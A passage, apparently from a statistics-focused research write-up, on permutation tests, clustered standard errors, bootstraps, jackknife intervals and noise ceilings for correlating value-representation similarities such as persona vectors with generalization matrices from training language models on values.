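Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, prefer double semi-partialling. Their simulations concern counts, such as the number of messages one person sends another. Each data set has three separate groups of 20 people, with 380 ordered pairs per group and 1,140 in total. The counts have a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the logarithm of the expected count is

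log m_ij = α + βx_ij + γz_ij + p_i + q_j

where each group has its own α. The predictors x and z correlate at 0.6 in most of the simulations. The row and column effects are large. A person whose row effect is one standard deviation above average sends 2.4 times as many messages as an average person.

The researchers fitted each data set with and without row and column effects, and studentized β with three standard errors. The model-based standard error assumes independent Poisson counts. A robust one, called HC3, allows the counts to vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, but still treats them as independent. The clustered standard error also allows for dependence between pairs that share a person. Dekker and Krause compared each statistic with a normal distribution and with its distribution over 999 relabellings. These are the false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests in 2,000 data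 sets with a γ of 0.5:

| Row and column effects in the model | Standard error | Normal distribution | Double semi-partialling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Model-based | 89.8% | 6.1% |
| No | HC3 | 26.0% | 4.8% |
| No | Clustered | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| Yes | Model-based | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Yes | HC3 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Yes | Clustered | 10.8% | 5.5% |

The worst result in the table, 89.8%, rose to 96% when each group had 100 people. Relabelling worked far better, even when the model left out the row and column effects. When the model included them, the relabelling tests had false-positive rates between 3.5% and 7.0% in every condition and for every standard error.

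Leaving out the row and column effects also made real relationships harder to detect. With a true β of 0.10, tests without the effects detected the relationship in 23% to 32% of data sets, compared with at least 99.9% for tests that included them. With a true β of 0.03, the detection rates were 7% to 9% without the effects and 31% to 87% with them. When the model omits the effects, differences between talkative and quiet people remain in the errors. Relabelling correctly counts those differences as noise that could produce a large β by chance, which keeps the test valid but lowers its power.

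### When the two predictors share only part of their structure

In the results above, relabelling the raw predictor gave nearly the same rates as double semi-partialling. The two schemes always give the same statistic on the real data, because replacing x with its residuals changes neither β nor its standard error as long as z stays in the regression. Their statistics can differ only on the relabelled data, and in those simulations x and its residuals had the same correlation within rows and columns.

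Dekker and Krause changed this by altering what the two predictors had in common. In one condition, x and z shared mainly row and column effects, as they would if both persona vectors and descriptions made broad values look similar to everything. In another, they shared mainly the part specific to each pair. These are the false-positive rates with the model-based standard error and no row and column effects in the model:

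| What the predictors share | People per group | Relabelling the raw predictor | Double semi-partialling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column effects | 20 | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| Row and column effects | 100 | 1.4% | 15.2% |
| Pair-specific part | 20 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| Pair-specific part | 100 | 20.2% | 7.3% |

The spread of β depends on how strongly the residuals of x, the part that z does not explain, correlate within rows and columns. When the predictors shared the pair-specific part, this correlation was 0.38 for the residuals but only 0.18 for the raw predictor. Relabelling the raw predictor therefore understated how much β could vary by chance. Double semi-partialling relabels the residuals instead, which preserves their correlation.

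Double semi-partialling did worse when the predictors shared row and column effects. People with high residuals then also tended to have high expected counts, and relabelling broke this connection. Adding each row's and column's average of z to the regression solved this problem, bringing the false-positive rate to between 4.0% and 6.3%. However, the averages did not improve the low detection rate in the original condition. Including full row and column effects fixed both problems, and the choice of scheme then made almost no difference.

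Persona and description similarities could well resemble the condition with a shared pair-specific part. Both should be high for near-duplicates, such as medical and legal guidance, but the value effects in persona vectors may come from the quality of the example responses, which is unrelated to the descriptions. In that case, relabelling the raw predictor would give too many false positives in a regression without row and column effects. A researcher can check this before running any test by computing the correlation within rows and columns for the persona cosines and for their residuals.

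### Do results for counts apply to steerability scores?

Steerability scores are continuous and lie between −1 and 1, so a Poisson model would not suit them. Some of the errors in Dekker and Krause's simulations are also specific to counts. Without row and column effects in the model, the counts varied much more than a Poisson distribution allows, which accounted for about 30% of the excess variance with a γ of 0.25 and about half with a γ of 0.5. Linear regression avoids this problem because it estimates the error variance from the data. The rest of the excess variance came from dependence between pairs that share a person, which also affects continuous scores.

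The equivalence between x and its residuals also holds for linear regression. The gain from row and column effects should carry over too, as a calculation with the additive model shows. In this example, two symmetric matrices for 66 values each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs that share a value. When the matrices are unrelated, the standard deviation of β is 0.076 without value effects in the regression, as for the matrix correlation, and about 0.022 with them. If the true β were 0.1, a valid 5% test would detect it 26% of the time without value effects and more than 99% of the time with them.

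The calculation assumes that the value effects are as large as in the illustration and that β is the same for differences between values and differences between pairs. Weaker value effects would make the gain smaller. Dekker and Krause's simulations were also favourable because the errors for the two directions of a pair were independent apart from the row and column effects, there was only one other predictor, and the fitted models used the true variance of the row and column effects. A generalization matrix may have correlated errors for the two directions and families of similar values.

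### Standard errors that allow for shared values

The clustered standard error is also available without any relabelling, and it is quicker to compute. For a linear regression, let x̃ be the part of persona similarity that the other terms in the regression do not explain, and let s = x̃e be its product with the residual for the same entry. The estimated variance of β is

Σ s_a·s_b / (Σ x̃²)²

where the upper sum runs over all combinations of two entries a and b that share at least one value, including each entry with itself. Ordinary robust standard errors include only the combinations of an entry with itself. The additional terms capture the dependence that value effects create.

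The reliability of this estimate depends on the number of values rather than the number of pairs, so it is unreliable when there are few values. In Dekker and Krause's simulations, a few people with large counts dominated the estimate, so with a γ of 0.5 the effective sample size was only about nine of the 60 people. Even when the data contained no row or column effects, a test using this standard error and a normal distribution had a false-positive rate of 7.5% to 9.5%. With 100 people per group, the rates were between 5.4% and 7.7% in the main condition.

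The estimated variance can also be zero or negative, because some products s_a·s_b are negative. Dekker and Krause exclude relabellings where this happens, and do not run the test if it happens in the real data. It happened in some relabellings when they used records of electronic messages between 32 researchers to test whether people wrote more to those they already knew. With row and column effects in the model, about 4% of the 9,999 relabellings gave a variance of zero or less.

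The same data show how much the choice of reference distribution matters. The coefficient for acquaintance was 4.5 times its clustered standard error. The usual t-distribution gives a p-value of 0.000007 for this result, while double semi-partialling gives 0.03. The usual tables assume that the statistic has a standard deviation of about 1 when there is no relationship, but under double semi-partialling it was at least 2. Dekker and Krause recommend reporting this standard deviation because the textbook p-value is unreliable when it is far from 1.

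For some data, theory does not guarantee a normal distribution even with many units. Tabord-Meehan proves normality when every unit belongs to only a few pairs, but not in general when some units belong to a growing number of pairs while others stay in a few. Tables of values don't have this problem, because every value appears in many entries. In the generalization matrix, each of the 49 trained values appears in 113 off-diagonal entries, and each of the other 17 appears in 49. The small number of values is a more serious concern, and the clustered standard error is safer as part of a relabelling test than by itself.

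### Modelling the dependence

Another approach is to model the dependence statistically and estimate β within that model. Hoff's additive and multiplicative effects model gives an interval for β without shuffling. Its inner-product term can also represent families of values.

The inner-product term is a particular problem for value similarities because a persona cosine is itself an inner product. A flexible enough term could reproduce much of the table of cosines and absorb their effect, shrinking the estimate of β towards zero even if persona vectors were good predictors. This shrinkage may be the right correction when a variable only stands in for unmeasured groups of units, as shared memberships may have done in Hoff's trade data. But in a generalization matrix, the term could remove exactly the structure that persona vectors are supposed to predict. Reporting β with and without the term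 would therefore be sensible.

### A test that is exact for any number of values

When the regression includes other predictors, most MRQAP tests are only approximately valid, and only when there are enough units. Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026), in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, developed a test whose false-positive rate cannot exceed the nominal level, however few units there are. Its main assumption is that, given the predictors, shuffling the rows and columns of the error matrix separately does not change the errors' joint distribution. Errors made up of independent row effects, column effects and remainders satisfy this assumption.

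The obstacle is that nobody observes the errors. The scores also contain the effect of description similarity, and shuffling the scores moves this along with the errors. The test deals with it in three steps:

1. For each shuffle, remove from the scores everything that description similarity could explain, both in its original order and in its shuffled order. If β is zero, only errors remain, before and after the shuffle.
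2. Compute the strength of the relationship with persona similarity in the unshuffled scores. Each shuffle removes something slightly different in step 1, so there is one result per shuffle. Keep the smallest.
3. Compare this minimum with the results for the shuffled scores, and compute the p-value as usual.

Taking the minimum keeps the test valid but makes it somewhat conservative, so it will miss some relationships that other tests detect. The basic version also requires that the spread of the errors not depend on the predictors, but Guo and colleagues provide an extension for cases where it does.

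Separate shuffles do not suit a full generalization matrix because they would move the diagonal entries, which measure the effect of training on the tested value itself, off the diagonal. They would also break any link between the errors for the two directions of a pair. The test is better suited to a block of the matrix in which no value appears as both a row and a column.

### When the matrix is not square

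Joint relabelling requires a square matrix, but 17 of the generalization matrix's 66 columns have no matching row. Swapping the names of honest feedback and one of these 17 values would leave honest feedback with a column of scores but no row.

The simplest solution is to drop the 17 columns. That leaves a square table with 2,352 off-diagonal entries, and any of the four schemes applies to it. But dropping the columns discards 833 entries, or 26% of the data, including all the evidence about values that no model was trained on.

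Double semi-partialling avoids this loss because it relabels the predictor, and the table of persona cosines is square. The test would run as follows:

1. Regress the persona cosines on the description cosines over all 2,145 pairs, and put the residuals in a 66-by-66 table.
2. Take the 49 rows that match the generalization matrix. Regress the 3,185 scores on these residuals and description similarity, with row and column effects, and studentize β with the clustered standard error.
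3. Relabel the full table of residuals, take the same 49 rows again, and repeat the regression.
4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times and compute the p-value.

The generalization matrix stays fixed, so its missing rows are not a problem. The residuals can also be computed over all 2,145 pairs, because subtracting any multiple of description similarity does not change β as long as description similarity is in the regression.

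This procedure assumes that all 66 values are exchangeable, and there is reason to doubt that. The 49 values with rows are the ones that had enough preference data in public collections. They may be more common in ordinary conversation than the other 17, which could affect both their persona vectors and how readily models learn them. A more cautious approach is to shuffle the 49 names among themselves and the 17 among themselves, which still allows about 2 × 10⁷⁷ orders. This restricted shuffle also works for relabelling the outcome or its residuals, because it never requires a missing row.

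Liu and colleagues' eight generalization matrices cover the same values, so putting them all in one regression would not provide eight times as many values. Dekker and Krause note that when networks have the same members, the members need to be relabelled the same way in every network, and the standard error also needs to allow for dependence between a member's entries in different networks. Shuffling each matrix separately would treat honest feedback in Olmo and honest feedback in Qwen as unrelated values, and make the result look more precise than it is.

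The 17 extra columns also form a useful block with the 49 rows. Its 833 scores measure how training on one set of values affects a separate set, so it has no diagonal and no pair that appears in both directions. The method of Guo and colleagues could therefore apply. They describe it for square tables, but its logic doesn't seem to require equal numbers of rows and columns. With only 17 columns, the test might miss a weak relationship. The researcher could get a larger block by splitting the 49 trained values in two. Using 24 of them as rows and the other 25 as columns, together with the 17, gives 1,008 scores.

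## How precise is a matrix correlation, and how can two of them be compared?

Two value representations can both pass a permutation test yet differ in how well they predict behaviour. Suppose persona vectors have a matrix correlation of 0.45 with a generalization matrix, behavioural embeddings have one of 0.35, and both p-values are 0.0001. A developer choosing between them would want to know how far each estimate might be from the true correlation, and whether the 0.10 difference would persist with other values or a second round of training.

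Joint relabelling can't give a confidence interval or test whether two correlations differ, because it only shows how correlations vary around zero when the matrices are unrelated. A confidence interval depends on how much the estimate varies around a true correlation near 0.45, which can be more or less than it varies around zero. The null hypothesis for the comparison is that both representations predict behaviour equally well, perhaps with correlations of 0.40. Relabelling the generalization matrix removes both relationships instead of removing only the difference between them.

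Researchers usually answer both questions with the bootstrap. It imitates repeating the study by drawing a new sample from the existing data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The researcher recomputes the correlation for thousands of such samples. The standard deviation of these correlations estimates the standard error, and the range covering their middle 95% is a simple confidence interval, called a percentile interval.

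### What to resample

A study of values contains several kinds of unit that a researcher could draw, and each gives a different interval:

| Unit drawn | What changes from draw to draw | Claim that the interval suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Single entries, as if they were independent | None, because the interval is too narrow |
| Values | Which values are on the list | Values in general |
| Scenarios | Which test conversations measure adherence | This list, with new scenarios |
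| Trained models | The random choices in training | This list, with new training runs |

Drawing pairs repeats the mistake of the textbook formula. In the earlier example of two unrelated 66-value matrices, it gives a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.076, so a 95% confidence interval would contain the true correlation only 42% of the time. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they correlate brain recordings between every pair of participants. *Characterizing the spatiotemporal features of functional connectivity across the white matter* cites earlier work in which drawing whole participants gave fewer false positives than drawing single entries, either form of permutation, or a t-test.

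Resampling scenarios shows how much the result depends on which conversations were in the test. In the study by Liu and colleagues, all models answered the same scenarios, so each resample must use the same set for every model, including the baseline. This source of error is probably modest. If scores on single scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over a value's roughly 339 scenarios would have a standard error of 0.016. By comparison, in the Qwen-3-8B matrix for DPO, training on one value changed adherence to another by an average of 0.10 in absolute terms.

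Resampling trained models requires several models for each value, trained with different random seeds. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their data provide no direct measure of how much a generalization matrix would change if they trained everything again. Training a second model for each of the 49 values would add 49 models per combination of base model and training method. They do report bootstrap intervals for their correlations, but what those intervals mean depends on which of these units they resampled.

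### Drawing a value twice

To bootstrap values, a researcher draws 66 names from the list with replacement and takes the matching rows and columns of both matrices. A typical draw contains about 42 different values. If a draw includes "honest feedback" twice, each resampled matrix has an entry comparing that value with itself. In a matrix of cosines, this entry is 1 by definition, so if both matrices contain cosines, they agree on an entry that carries no information.

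About one entry in 66 is a false pair of this kind, which is enough to inflate the correlation. If the genuine cosines in both matrices averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a cosine of 1 would be four standard deviations above the average, and the false pairs would give two unrelated matrices an average Pearson correlation of about 0.2. The Spearman correlation would be only about 0.04 because it uses ranks. A generalization matrix does have real measurements on its diagonal, but including them would also raise the correlation, because training nearly always strengthens the value it targets and the matching cosine is always 1.

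Leaving out the false pairs solves this. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) do so in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* because such pairs would make every model look better than it is. *Individuals who see the good in the bad engage distinctive default network* describes the same step for correlations between people's brain activity. The entries that pair honest feedback with other values stay in, and each appears twice. In effect, each remaining pair is weighted by the product of how many times its two values were drawn.

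Even without the false pairs, this bootstrap overstates the variance somewhat. The number of times a value appears has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. The product of two such numbers has a variance of about 3, so the bootstrap counts noise specific to single pairs three times over. It counts the value effects correctly, and they usually matter more. In the example with a true standard error of 0.076, the bootstrap gives about 0.081. If one of the matrices has no value effects, as with evenly spaced values on Schwartz's circle, it gives 0.037 instead of 0.022. The intervals are then much wider than necessary, but they don't overstate the certainty of a result.

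For a generalization matrix with 49 rows and 66 columns, the researcher can draw 49 values from those that have a trained model and 17 from the rest, which keeps the matrix the same size in every resample. A value drawn twice among the 49 then contributes two rows and two columns.

### Leaving out one value at a time

The jackknife avoids false pairs because it never uses a value twice. The researcher removes one value with its row and column, recomputes the matrix correlation, puts the value back and removes the next. With n values, this gives n correlations r₋₁ to r₋ₙ, with an average of r̄. The standard error is

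SE = √[ (n − 1)/n · Σ (r₋ᵢ − r̄)² ]

The sum of squares needs the large multiplier because lists that differ by one value are nearly identical, so the n correlations vary much less than the results of separate studies would.

In the invented example with two matrices of four values, the Pearson correlation was 0.75. Removing one value at a time changes it to 0.66 without honest feedback, 0.98 without admitting uncertainty, 0.94 without acknowledging distress and 0.65 without considering third parties. These four results give a standard error of 0.26. Four values are far too few for a trustworthy interval, but in this example admitting uncertainty lowers the correlation most. In a real study, a researcher could look for a value whose removal changes the result noticeably, then check whether its description or example responses were faulty.

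With 66 values, the jackknife takes 66 recalculations, while a bootstrap takes thousands. The jackknife counts pair-specific noise twice, so in the example it gives a standard error of 0.079. The bootstrap gives 0.081, and the true standard error is 0.076. The interval is the correlation plus or minus about two standard errors. For a correlation near 1, it is better to apply the jackknife to Fisher's transformation of the correlation, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], and convert the ends of the interval back, which keeps them below 1.

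### This list of values or values in general?

Whether to resample values depends on the claim. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of how the brain represents finger movements. It covered all five fingers, and "there are no other fingers to generalize to", so resampling fingers would add uncertainty irrelevant to the question. They contrast this with studies of vision, where the conclusion should apply to photographs in general, not just those in the experiment.

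Values can be treated as a fixed set, like fingers, or as a sample from a larger set, like photographs. A company might want to know only which representation better predicts training effects among the 66 values in its own document. Its confidence interval should then come from new scenarios and new training runs, with the list held fixed. A broader conclusion, that activations predict generalization better than descriptions do, would be of little interest if it depended on which 66 values were on the list, so its interval should come from resampling values. Brain studies make both choices. *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* resamples participants 500 times and keeps brain locations fixed to find a confidence interval for the correlation between two average brain maps.

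The bootstrap treats the list as a random sample from a population. For Liu and colleagues' list, that population is at best the set of values that would have passed the same filters, so resampling cannot extend the result to the rules the filters excluded.

If a list contains families of similar values, each draw should take whole families. For example, a draw should include all three of medical, legal and professional guidance or none of them, because a new list would probably not include one independently of the others. Drawing the values separately makes the interval too narrow. In the earlier example of 33 values that each appear twice, it gives a standard error of about 0.08 instead of 0.11. Removing the pairs within families is a separate check of whether the correlation depends on those pairs. When Geng and colleagues removed all pairs of traits in the same cluster, the correlation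 between their human and model matrices fell from 0.77 to 0.71.

### Generalizing to new values and new models together

Some claims are about values and models in general, so both should vary. Schütt and colleagues developed a method for the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where a result should hold for new people and new images. In their experiments, several people see the same set of images. For each person, the researchers compute the distance between the brain activity patterns for each pair of images, then measure how well a theory, such as a layer of a neural network, predicts these distances.

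The obvious approach is to draw people and images at random in the same bootstrap. Schütt and colleagues show that this counts measurement noise three times. Let the variance of the result have a part V_p from the choice of people, a part V_c from the choice of conditions and a part V_e from noise. The true variance is V_p + V_c + V_e. Drawing only people gives V_p + V_e, because noise differs between people. Drawing only conditions gives V_c + V_e for the same reason, and drawing both gives V_p + V_c + 3V_e. The researchers therefore run all three bootstraps and combine them:

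corrected variance = 2 × (people only + conditions only) − both

If V_p = 1, V_c = 4 and V_e = 2, the two single bootstraps give variances of 3 and 6, and the double bootstrap gives 11. The corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which is the true total. The exact formula has extra factors such as (N − 1)/N, which matter for small samples. To prevent impossible results, the researchers keep the estimate between the larger single-bootstrap variance and the double-bootstrap variance.

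They tested their methods on simulated data in which two theories were equally good. They generated a random table of distances for each theory, standardized both tables, and used their average as the truth, so each theory had the same correlation with it. They then simulated between 5 and 40 people and between 5 and 160 conditions, added noise, and counted how often a nominal 5% test declared one theory better.

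With the conditions fixed, tests that resampled only people had false-positive rates close to 5% for samples of more than 20 people. For smaller samples, the rate was about 7% when the test combined the bootstrap variance with a t-distribution, and up to 12% when it used the percentile interval. The bootstrap variance divides by N instead of the unbiased N − 1, which makes it 20% too small with five people. If all five people have a positive correlation, every bootstrap average is also positive, so the percentile interval makes the result significant at any threshold.

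A second simulation made the two theories equally good over 1,000 conditions but gave each experiment only a random subset. Tests that didn't account for this random choice had false-positive rates of up to 60%, and the rate rose with the number of people. One theory is slightly better by luck in any subset, and recording more people gives a more precise estimate of that advantage. Training more seeds on the same 66 values would have the same effect on a claim about values in general. Tests that resampled conditions kept the rate below 1%, but being this strict would make them miss some real differences.

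Schütt and colleagues also ran 300,000 simulations that were more realistic, generating artificial brain scans from AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They compared the bootstrap's standard deviation with the actual variation between simulated experiments. The corrected bootstrap was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 conditions. With fewer conditions, resampling conditions overstated the uncertainty. By the 40-condition standard, 66 values are enough, but Schwartz's ten are too few.

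Language models would take the place of people in a study of values. Liu and colleagues have only eight combinations of base model and training method, well below 20. Schütt and colleagues' rule for such small samples is to use a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller sample size. For eight models the multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval about 20% wider. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because the eight come from only four base models in two families. It may be more honest to treat the models as fixed, resample the values, and limit the conclusion to these models.

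### Comparing two representations

The developer in the opening example has three matrices over the same values, namely the persona cosines, the behavioural cosines and the generalization matrix. To get an interval for the difference between the two correlations, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Compute both correlations with the generalization matrix and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw values with replacement, and apply this same draw to all three matrices. Leave out the false pairs.
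3. Recompute both correlations and their difference. For Spearman correlations, rank the entries again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the original difference plus or minus about two standard deviations of the recomputed differences.

Using one draw for all three matrices matters because the two correlations share much of their luck. A draw with many easily predicted values raises both. If the standard errors are s₁ and s₂, and the two estimates correlate at c across draws, the standard error of the difference is

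√(s₁² + s₂² − 2c·s₁·s₂)

If both standard errors are 0.08 and c is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.036, and the interval for the difference of 0.10 runs from 0.03 to 0.17. With a separate draw for each correlation, c would be zero and the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.32. Comparing the two single intervals by eye would be just as misleading, because they run from 0.29 to 0.61 and from 0.19 to 0.51 and overlap heavily, although the difference is clearly above zero.

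The jackknife works the same way if the researcher removes each value from all three matrices and applies the formula to the differences. With several generalization matrices, one can average each representation's correlations over them within every draw. Five representations give ten pairwise comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require 99.5% intervals instead of 95%.

This procedure and MRQAP can lead to different conclusions. MRQAP tests whether persona vectors improve prediction when added to behavioural embeddings, which they can do even if they predict less well alone. The difference between correlations shows which representation is the better choice if the developer can use only one.

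Schütt and colleagues regard comparisons between theories as more informative than tests against zero, which they call "a low bar". Images that look alike tend to be close together in almost any representation, so even a poor theory usually correlates positively with brain data. Values with similar meanings are likely to be close together in the same way.

### Weighting entries by their errors

An ordinary matrix correlation gives all entries the same weight, although some combinations of entries are much noisier than others. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, worked out the error covariances for squared distances between activity patterns. Noise in pattern 1 affects its differences from both pattern 2 and pattern 3. If all patterns have equal and independent noise, these two differences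 correlate at 0.5, and the squared distances correlate at 0.25 when the true distances are zero. Distances that share no pattern are uncorrelated.

Let d be the list of distances in one matrix, m the corresponding list in the other, and V the table of error covariances. The whitened similarity is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)]

Multiplying by the inverse of V reduces the weight of noisy combinations of entries. If all errors were independent and equally large, the formula would become the ordinary cosine between the two lists. Subtracting each list's average first gives a whitened version of the Pearson correlation.

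For K patterns, the noisiest combination is the overall average distance, whose error variance is K times that of pair-specific patterns. Differences between the row averages, which are the value effects of the additive model, have K/2 times the error variance of pair-specific patterns. With 66 values, whitening would therefore give value effects 1/33 of the weight of pair-specific patterns. This resembles adding row and column effects to a regression, except that whitening doesn't remove the value effects completely.

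Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated three brain-imaging experiments, with 5 finger movements, 31 finger movements and 92 images, and counted how often each measure identified the theory that had generated the data. Whitening improved accuracy, often bringing it close to the best that any method could achieve. In earlier simulations, ignoring the covariances had reduced the number of correct decisions by 3% to 12%. The gain from whitening grew with the number of conditions. Schütt and colleagues also found that whitened measures performed better on average in recordings from mice, although some brain areas were easier to identify without whitening.

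The whitened cosine tends to be high, often close to 1, because any theory that predicts positive distances scores higher when the true distances are positive. A whitened cosine of 0.9 can therefore indicate a much weaker match than an ordinary correlation of 0.9. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the value for a null model in which all conditions are equally far apart.

For values, whitening is best suited to comparing the vectors of two models. With ordinary distances and equal, independent noise, the whitened cosine equals linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between neural networks. Researchers can compute CKA directly from the vectors. A generalization matrix contains changes in behaviour, so the covariances for squared distances don't apply to it. Its errors come from scenarios, baselines and training runs, and estimating their covariances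 would take repeated runs. Whitening also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of values, so a whitened correlation still needs a bootstrap or jackknife over values.

### Noise ceilings

If the behavioural measurements are noisy, even a perfect theory would correlate with them at less than 1. The correlation it would achieve is called the noise ceiling, and a correlation of 0.45 is better judged against this ceiling than against 1. Suppose a researcher trains every model twice and the two generalization matrices correlate at 0.81. If the errors of the two rounds are independent, 0.81 is the reliability, which is the share of the variance that is repeatable. A predictor that captured exactly the repeatable part would correlate with either matrix at √0.81, or 0.9.

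Schütt and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. For the upper bound, they find the matrix that best fits all participants and compute its average correlation with the individual matrices. For Pearson correlations, the best-fitting matrix is the average of the standardized matrices. This bound is too high because the average contains each participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they predict each participant's matrix from the average of the others, which gives too low a value because that average is itself noisy. With five training runs in place of participants and a reliability of 0.81, the bounds would be about 0.87 and 0.92, around the true ceiling of 0.90.

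The ceiling that Liu and colleagues got by symmetrising each generalization matrix, between 0.86 and 0.92, has a different meaning. If the entries for the two directions of a pair correlate at a and have equal variances, a square matrix has a symmetrised ceiling of

√[(1 + a)/2]

For a matrix of random numbers, a is zero and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.71, although nothing in the matrix is repeatable. A noise-free matrix with very different effects in the two directions would also have a ceiling well below 1. The ceiling therefore reflects both asymmetry and noise and can't serve as an estimate of reliability. If it came from a square matrix, a ceiling between 0.86 and 0.92 would mean that the two directions correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

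A researcher could find a proper ceiling for cosines by symmetrising the matrix from one round of training and correlating it with the matrix from another. A partial substitute in the existing data is the correlations between the DPO generalization matrices of the four base models, which range from 0.89 to 0.93. Random variation between single training runs would lower these correlations, so it can't be large. But the models share their scenarios and training data, and an error that affects all of them in the same way raises the correlations. For example, a badly written set of scenarios for honest feedback would distort the same column in every matrix and look like a repeatable result.

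## Which value representation predicts behaviour best, once the dependence is counted?

Liu and colleagues report that the best activation-based similarities correlate at 0.45 with the generalization matrix, while similarities between descriptions correlate at 0.05. They conclude that activations predict significantly better. This large difference would probably remain significant once dependence is properly counted, but some of the smaller ones might not.

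### The two headline figures

With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.076 for unrelated matrices, the correlation of 0.45 is almost six standard deviations from zero. The correlation of 0.05 for descriptions is less than one standard deviation from zero, with a p-value of about 0.5. Treating the 3,185 off-diagonal entries of a generalization matrix as independent would lower that p-value to about 0.005, and most researchers would then call descriptions a weak but real predictor.

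This calculation uses only published figures, not the underlying data. The standard deviation is 0.076 if entries sharing a value correlate at 0.3 in both matrices. If they correlated at 0.5, the highest figure the additive model allows, it would be 0.124, and 0.45 would still be 3.6 standard deviations from zero. The 0.076 is also specific to two symmetric 66-by-66 tables. For a table of 49 rows and 66 columns, a correlation of 0.3 gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 if a value's row effect is unrelated to its column effect, and 0.08 if the two are equal.

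The gap of 0.40 between the two correlations is also too large to attribute to chance. If each correlation had a standard error of 0.08 and their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.18 to 0.62. If the errors were positively correlated, the interval would be narrower.

The correlation for descriptions is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.076, which is compatible with values from −0.10 to 0.20, so the data don't show that descriptions are useless. The sentence-embedding model probably didn't cause the weak result, since behavioural embeddings come from the same model and predicted much better. Descriptions of 10 to 25 words may leave out most of what training on a value changes.

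Liu and colleagues also say that activation-based methods significantly outperform behavioural embeddings. This difference is smaller, and only a paired comparison can establish it. With the standard error of 0.036 from the earlier paired example, a gap would have to exceed about 0.07 to be significant if it were the only one tested, or about 0.10 after correcting for all ten comparisons among five representations.

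An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion, but is much weaker evidence. In *may research note*, Liu describes training models on nine rules, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Persona-vector similarity correlated at about 0.32 with the resulting generalization matrix. The matrix has 72 off-diagonal entries, a number of data points Liu calls "pretty limited". The correlation would have a p-value of 0.006 if the entries were independent. But if entries sharing a rule correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is between 0.19 and 0.25, and the p-value is between 0.09 and 0.20.

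### What the published intervals cover

Liu and colleagues give 95% bootstrap intervals for their correlations but don't state what they resampled. For a later comparison of taxonomies, they describe the intervals as based on "bootstrapped steerability metrics", which suggests they resampled the test results and kept the list of values fixed. They may have done the same for the main results.

For a correlation of 0.45 in one matrix, resampling single entries would give an interval of about ±0.03, while resampling values would give about ±0.15 under the assumptions above. If Liu and colleagues resampled only the test results, the word "significantly" applies to these 66 values, not to values in general.

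### How good is a correlation of 0.45?

A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the ranks. Liu and colleagues estimated that a symmetric predictor could reach a correlation of at most 0.89 overall, with ceilings of 0.90 to 0.92 for the four DPO matrices and 0.86 to 0.87 for the four SFT matrices. The best representations reach about half the overall ceiling.

That ceiling reflects asymmetry as well as noise, so it doesn't show how repeatable the results are. Liu measured repeatability in *may research note*, where matrices from different splits of the training data correlated at about 0.8. If that were the reliability of a matrix, the noise ceiling would be √0.8, coincidentally also about 0.89. But the 0.8 correlation comes from nine rules and an older model, so it may not hold for the 66 values.

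Results from other training runs provide a more practical comparison:

| Predictor of a generalization matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.05 |
| Best activation-based similarity | 0.45 |
| A matrix from the other training method | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| A matrix from another base model with the same training method | 0.87 to 0.94 |

A developer who has already trained one model on every value can therefore use the results to predict the side effects in another model much better than with persona vectors. Persona vectors are useful when nobody has done that training.

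Better example responses would probably not close the gap. Liu and colleagues also computed representations from the DPO training pairs, which a developer making a prediction in advance might not have. On the 49 values with such pairs, this improved persona vectors modestly but not significantly, and made gradient representations worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that generic examples contrast supporting and opposing responses more sharply than real preference data does.

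### Eight set-ups are not eight replications

The figure of 0.45 summarizes eight combinations of base model and training method. Treating them as eight independent studies would cut the standard deviation of a chance correlation from 0.076 to 0.027. For descriptions, treating all 25,480 pooled entries as independent observations would give a correlation of 0.05 a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵.

All eight set-ups use the same values and the same test scenarios. If the value effects in one persona-vector matrix happen to match those in one generalization matrix, they will probably match in the others too. The persona-vector matrices correlate with each other at 0.84 on average, and the generalization matrices at 0.76. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of 0.64 for how strongly the chance errors in two set-ups correlate. Eight estimates with that correlation are worth

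8 / (1 + 7 × 0.64) = 1.5

independent ones. The standard deviation then falls only from 0.076 to 0.063.

The taxonomy results of Liu and colleagues provide a check on this estimate. For each set-up, they scored how well a taxonomy groups values with similar training effects, in standard deviations above random groupings. Their own taxonomy averaged 2.20 across the eight set-ups and scored 2.61 in a pooled test. If the set-ups had been independent, pooling would have multiplied the average by √8, to about 6.2. The actual increase implies about 1.4 independent set-ups, and the same calculation for two other taxonomies gives 1.3 and 1.5.

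Testing more base models would show whether the result holds beyond the Olmo and Qwen families, but it would do little to rule out that the result is due to chance in which values were on the list.

### General influence or specific pairs?

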